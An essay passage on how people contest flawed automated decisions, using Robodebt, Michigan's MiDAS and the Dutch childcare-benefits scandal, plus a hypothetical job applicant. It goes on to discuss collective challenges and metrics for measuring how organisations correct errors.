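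The Federal Court found in 2021 that the government had unlawfully raised about A$1.76 billion in debts against some 433,000 people. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme reported in July 2023 that government lawyers had advised officials in 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging didn't fit the legislation. The commission called Robodebt "crude and cruel" and made 57 recommendations. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay victims a further A$475 million, on top of refunds and an earlier settlement.

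Michigan's MiDAS system, launched in October 2013, checked unemployment claims for fraud. It compared claims with employers' records and sent people a questionnaire if the two didn't match. If someone didn't reply within ten days, the system could issue a fraud finding without human involvement. Many people never saw the questionnaire, because it went to an online account they had stopped using. The penalty was up to four times the disputed amount.

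Michigan later re-examined these findings, including those nobody had appealed, which gave error rates that appeal figures can't provide. Of the 40,195 findings the computer made alone, 85% were wrong. Of another 22,589 with some human involvement, 44% were wrong. In total, about 44,000 findings of fraud were false. The often-quoted figure of 93% comes from an earlier review of about 22,000 cases. Human involvement didn't necessarily halve the error rate, since staff may have handled different kinds of cases, but 44% is still a terrible error rate for a process that involved people. Michigan's Supreme Court ruled in 2022 that claimants could seek damages from the state, which then settled for $20 million.

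The Dutch childcare-benefits scandal involved a self-learning model, which the tax authority used from 2013 to help choose which claims its staff should check. The Dutch data protection authority found in 2020 that the model had used applicants' nationality (Dutch or not) as a risk indicator, and that this was unlawful and discriminatory.

But the model only selected people for checks. The worst damage came from a rule that officials applied. If parents couldn't prove that they had paid their full share of the childcare costs, the authority could demand the whole year's benefit back, often tens of thousands of euros. Many families also came under suspicion through investigations of childcare agencies rather than through the model. A parliamentary committee described "unprecedented injustice" in December 2020, and the government resigned the next month. By 2025 nearly 70,000 parents had applied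 for compensation, and the authorities had recognised more than 40,000 as victims. A second parliamentary inquiry concluded in 2024 that something similar could happen again.

| | Robodebt | MiDAS | Dutch childcare benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who could challenge? | Each recipient, through internal review and then a tribunal | Each claimant, within 30 days of a notice that many never saw | Each parent, but the highest administrative court backed the strict rule until October 2019 |
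| Who had the evidence? | Recipients, if they had kept old payslips; the government had the legal advice | The agency and employers | The tax authority, which gave some parents incomplete or blacked-out files |
| Who was obliged to act? | The department, which had to prove each debt | The agency, which had to give notice and establish fraud | The tax authority and its ministers |
| What stopped it? | A test case and a class action, after years of campaigning | A federal lawsuit by claimants and a trade union | Journalists, members of parliament and a change of course by the court |

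People in all three countries had a formal right to challenge the decision. The bodies that heard their cases could cancel individual debts but could not, or did not, stop the system, and the power to stop it lay with the organisations collecting the money.

Cohen and Suzor (2024), in *Contesting the public interest in AI governance*, credit the exposure of Robodebt to complaints, social media campaigns, press coverage that began with a whistleblower, class actions, and investigations by the ombudsman, the Senate and the Royal Commission. It is hard to tell which of these mattered most. Such cases are also famous because individual complaints failed, so they can't show how often an agency quietly fixes a fault after a few complaints, without an inquiry.

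### From one complaint to a repaired system

For Joan's complaint to get the software repaired, the person who handles it has to record why the score was wrong, not just that it was. Someone has to notice other complaints with the same cause and tell whoever controls the software, who then has to repair it or get the provider to do so. Finally, the retailer should look for applicants who suffered from the same fault but never complained.

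Organisations can interrupt this process by settling cases one at a time. From 2017, members of an Australian tribunal ruled that averaging alone could not establish a debt. The government neither appealed nor changed the scheme. Other recipients couldn't rely on the rulings because decisions at that level were not published. When Madeleine Masterton challenged her debt in the Federal Court in 2019, the government recalculated it as zero and argued that there was nothing left to decide. It did not concede that a debt based on averaging was unlawful until the next case, brought by Deanna Amato, that November.

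A settlement is often the best result for the person who gets it. Masterton no longer had a debt, and Joan would rather have an interview this week than a judgment next year. But it disadvantages people with the same problem who haven't complained. An organisation can reduce that disadvantage by recording the cause of every error it concedes, including in cases it settles. *Accountability Capture* (2025) observes that almost any kind of record can support accountability in Bovens's sense if it helps an actor give an account to a forum. Abiri goes further and wants reviews to have published timelines and remedies that correct rules as well as outcomes.

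Records can easily miss the cause of an error, though. If the complaints officer writes "candidate supplied missing certificate", it will look from the retailer's records as if Joan made the mistake. Even an accurate record is of little use if the contract doesn't require the provider to respond to it. In its next contract, the retailer could ask the provider to investigate faults by a set deadline and list the software versions affected.

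### Challenging a system together

When people can only complain individually, one rejected applicant has to start a process that could help hundreds. Cohen and Suzor argue that groups need their own ways to contest AI, and they set three conditions: people must be able to organise, power must be divided so that someone other than the company's leaders can check decisions, and the public must have information the company doesn't control. They write mainly about companies that develop AI, but the conditions also apply to the retailer.

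Most existing procedures fall short because they handle individual complaints. Class actions help in some cases, but claimants need a recognised legal claim, courts may insist on assessing each person's loss separately, and a company's terms of service may create further barriers. Cohen and Suzor suggest letting public interest groups help set rules and take part in audits, giving them the right to request information from companies, and creating public databases where people can report incidents. They mention Turkopticon, a website where people who do small online jobs on Amazon's Mechanical Turk review the clients who post those jobs. A similar site for job applicants might have shown Joan that other people with two-page CVs had also been told they lacked a qualification.

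Collective action can work within days, though it took over four years to stop Robodebt. *From Stem to Stern* (Balayn, Pi and colleagues, 2024) uses the British exam protests of 2020 as an example of contesting an algorithm. With exams cancelled because of the pandemic, a statistical formula adjusted the grades that teachers had proposed. Students in England got their results on 13 August and protested in the streets with signs such as "Your algorithm does not know me". The government abandoned the formula on 17 August.

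The students had advantages that welfare recipients lacked. They all received their results on the same day, they knew one another, and many could compare the result with the grade their teachers had expected. Robodebt's debt letters went out separately and privately over several years. Rejected applicants don't know one another as classmates do, but an organisation could publish the faults it has confirmed so that people can recognise their own case.

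The other objection is that collective channels favour people who are already organised. Cohen and Suzor provide some of the evidence themselves. Companies pay more attention to groups that represent major sources of revenue, and a study of online participation schemes in Madrid and Taiwan found that well-connected citizens exploited the rules. A union might negotiate better treatment for warehouse staff seeking promotion but overlook outside applicants like Joan.

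Cohen and Suzor reply that groups will coordinate whether or not the rules recognise them, and that without formal channels, influence depends even more on personal contacts and scandal. They would make access depend on objective criteria instead of invitations, and let members of official bodies publish dissenting opinions. Their reply is plausible, but they acknowledge that such arrangements need more experiments. Applying for recognition as a group also takes time and skill. Collective challenges therefore work best as an addition to individual ones. The union can ask for an audit of the software, and Joan can still get her own file reopened if the union isn't interested.

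### What an organisation can measure

An organisation can find out how well it corrects mistakes without waiting for a protest. It probably already has the data for at least five measures, but all of them can mislead and most are easy to manipulate.

| Measure | How it misleads | How someone could game it |
|---|---|---|
| Overrides by staff | Good and useless reviewers can have the same rate | Set a quota, so that staff override outputs at random |
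| Appeals overturned | It leaves out everyone who didn't appeal | Settle strong cases informally before they count as appeals |
| Time to correction | It leaves out cases that are still open | Close the easy cases first, or restart the clock by asking for another document |
| Repeat errors | It falls when people give up complaining | Record the same fault under several names |
| Changes made after complaints | It counts trivial and harmful changes | Reword the rejection letter and report an improvement |

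Suppose the retailer receives 20 justified complaints. It corrects 15 in an average of 6 days, and the other 5 are still open after 120 days. It could truthfully report an average time to correction of 6 days, but with the open cases included, the average would be 34.5 days and rising. Organisations should also count the days from the wrong decision, not from the complaint. Some people in Michigan whom the computer accused in 2013 were not cleared until the state finished its review in 2017, even if a clerk then dealt with their files in an afternoon.

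A count of repeat errors is reliable only if employees label the same problem the same way. If one employee records Joan's problem as "document error" and another records the next case as "candidate information incomplete", the retailer will see two unrelated faults. The retailer could estimate how often this happens by having one person relabel a sample of complaints without seeing the original labels.

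Changes made after complaints are the closest of the five to system-level control, but they may not fix the fault. The retailer can test a change by running the CVs from past complaints through the new version. If the software now reads Joan's second page, the fault is gone for CVs like hers. The retailer should also rerun a sample of CVs that the old version read correctly, in case the change has broken something else.

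As a sixth measure, the retailer could look back at each confirmed fault and count how many people it affected and how many of them got a corrected decision. If the software had dropped a page from 30 of the 400 applications and the retailer corrected only Joan's, the figure would be 1 in 30. Michigan's review was this kind of search, but it took a lawsuit and several years to get it. Handling complaints politely would do little to improve the measure, because it includes people who never complained.

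Its weakness is that an employer has to search for faults before it can count the people affected. An employer that searches carefully will report more victims than one that never looks, so it may appear worse. A regulator or works council that received the figures would therefore need the power to ask how the employer had searched and to repeat part of the search.
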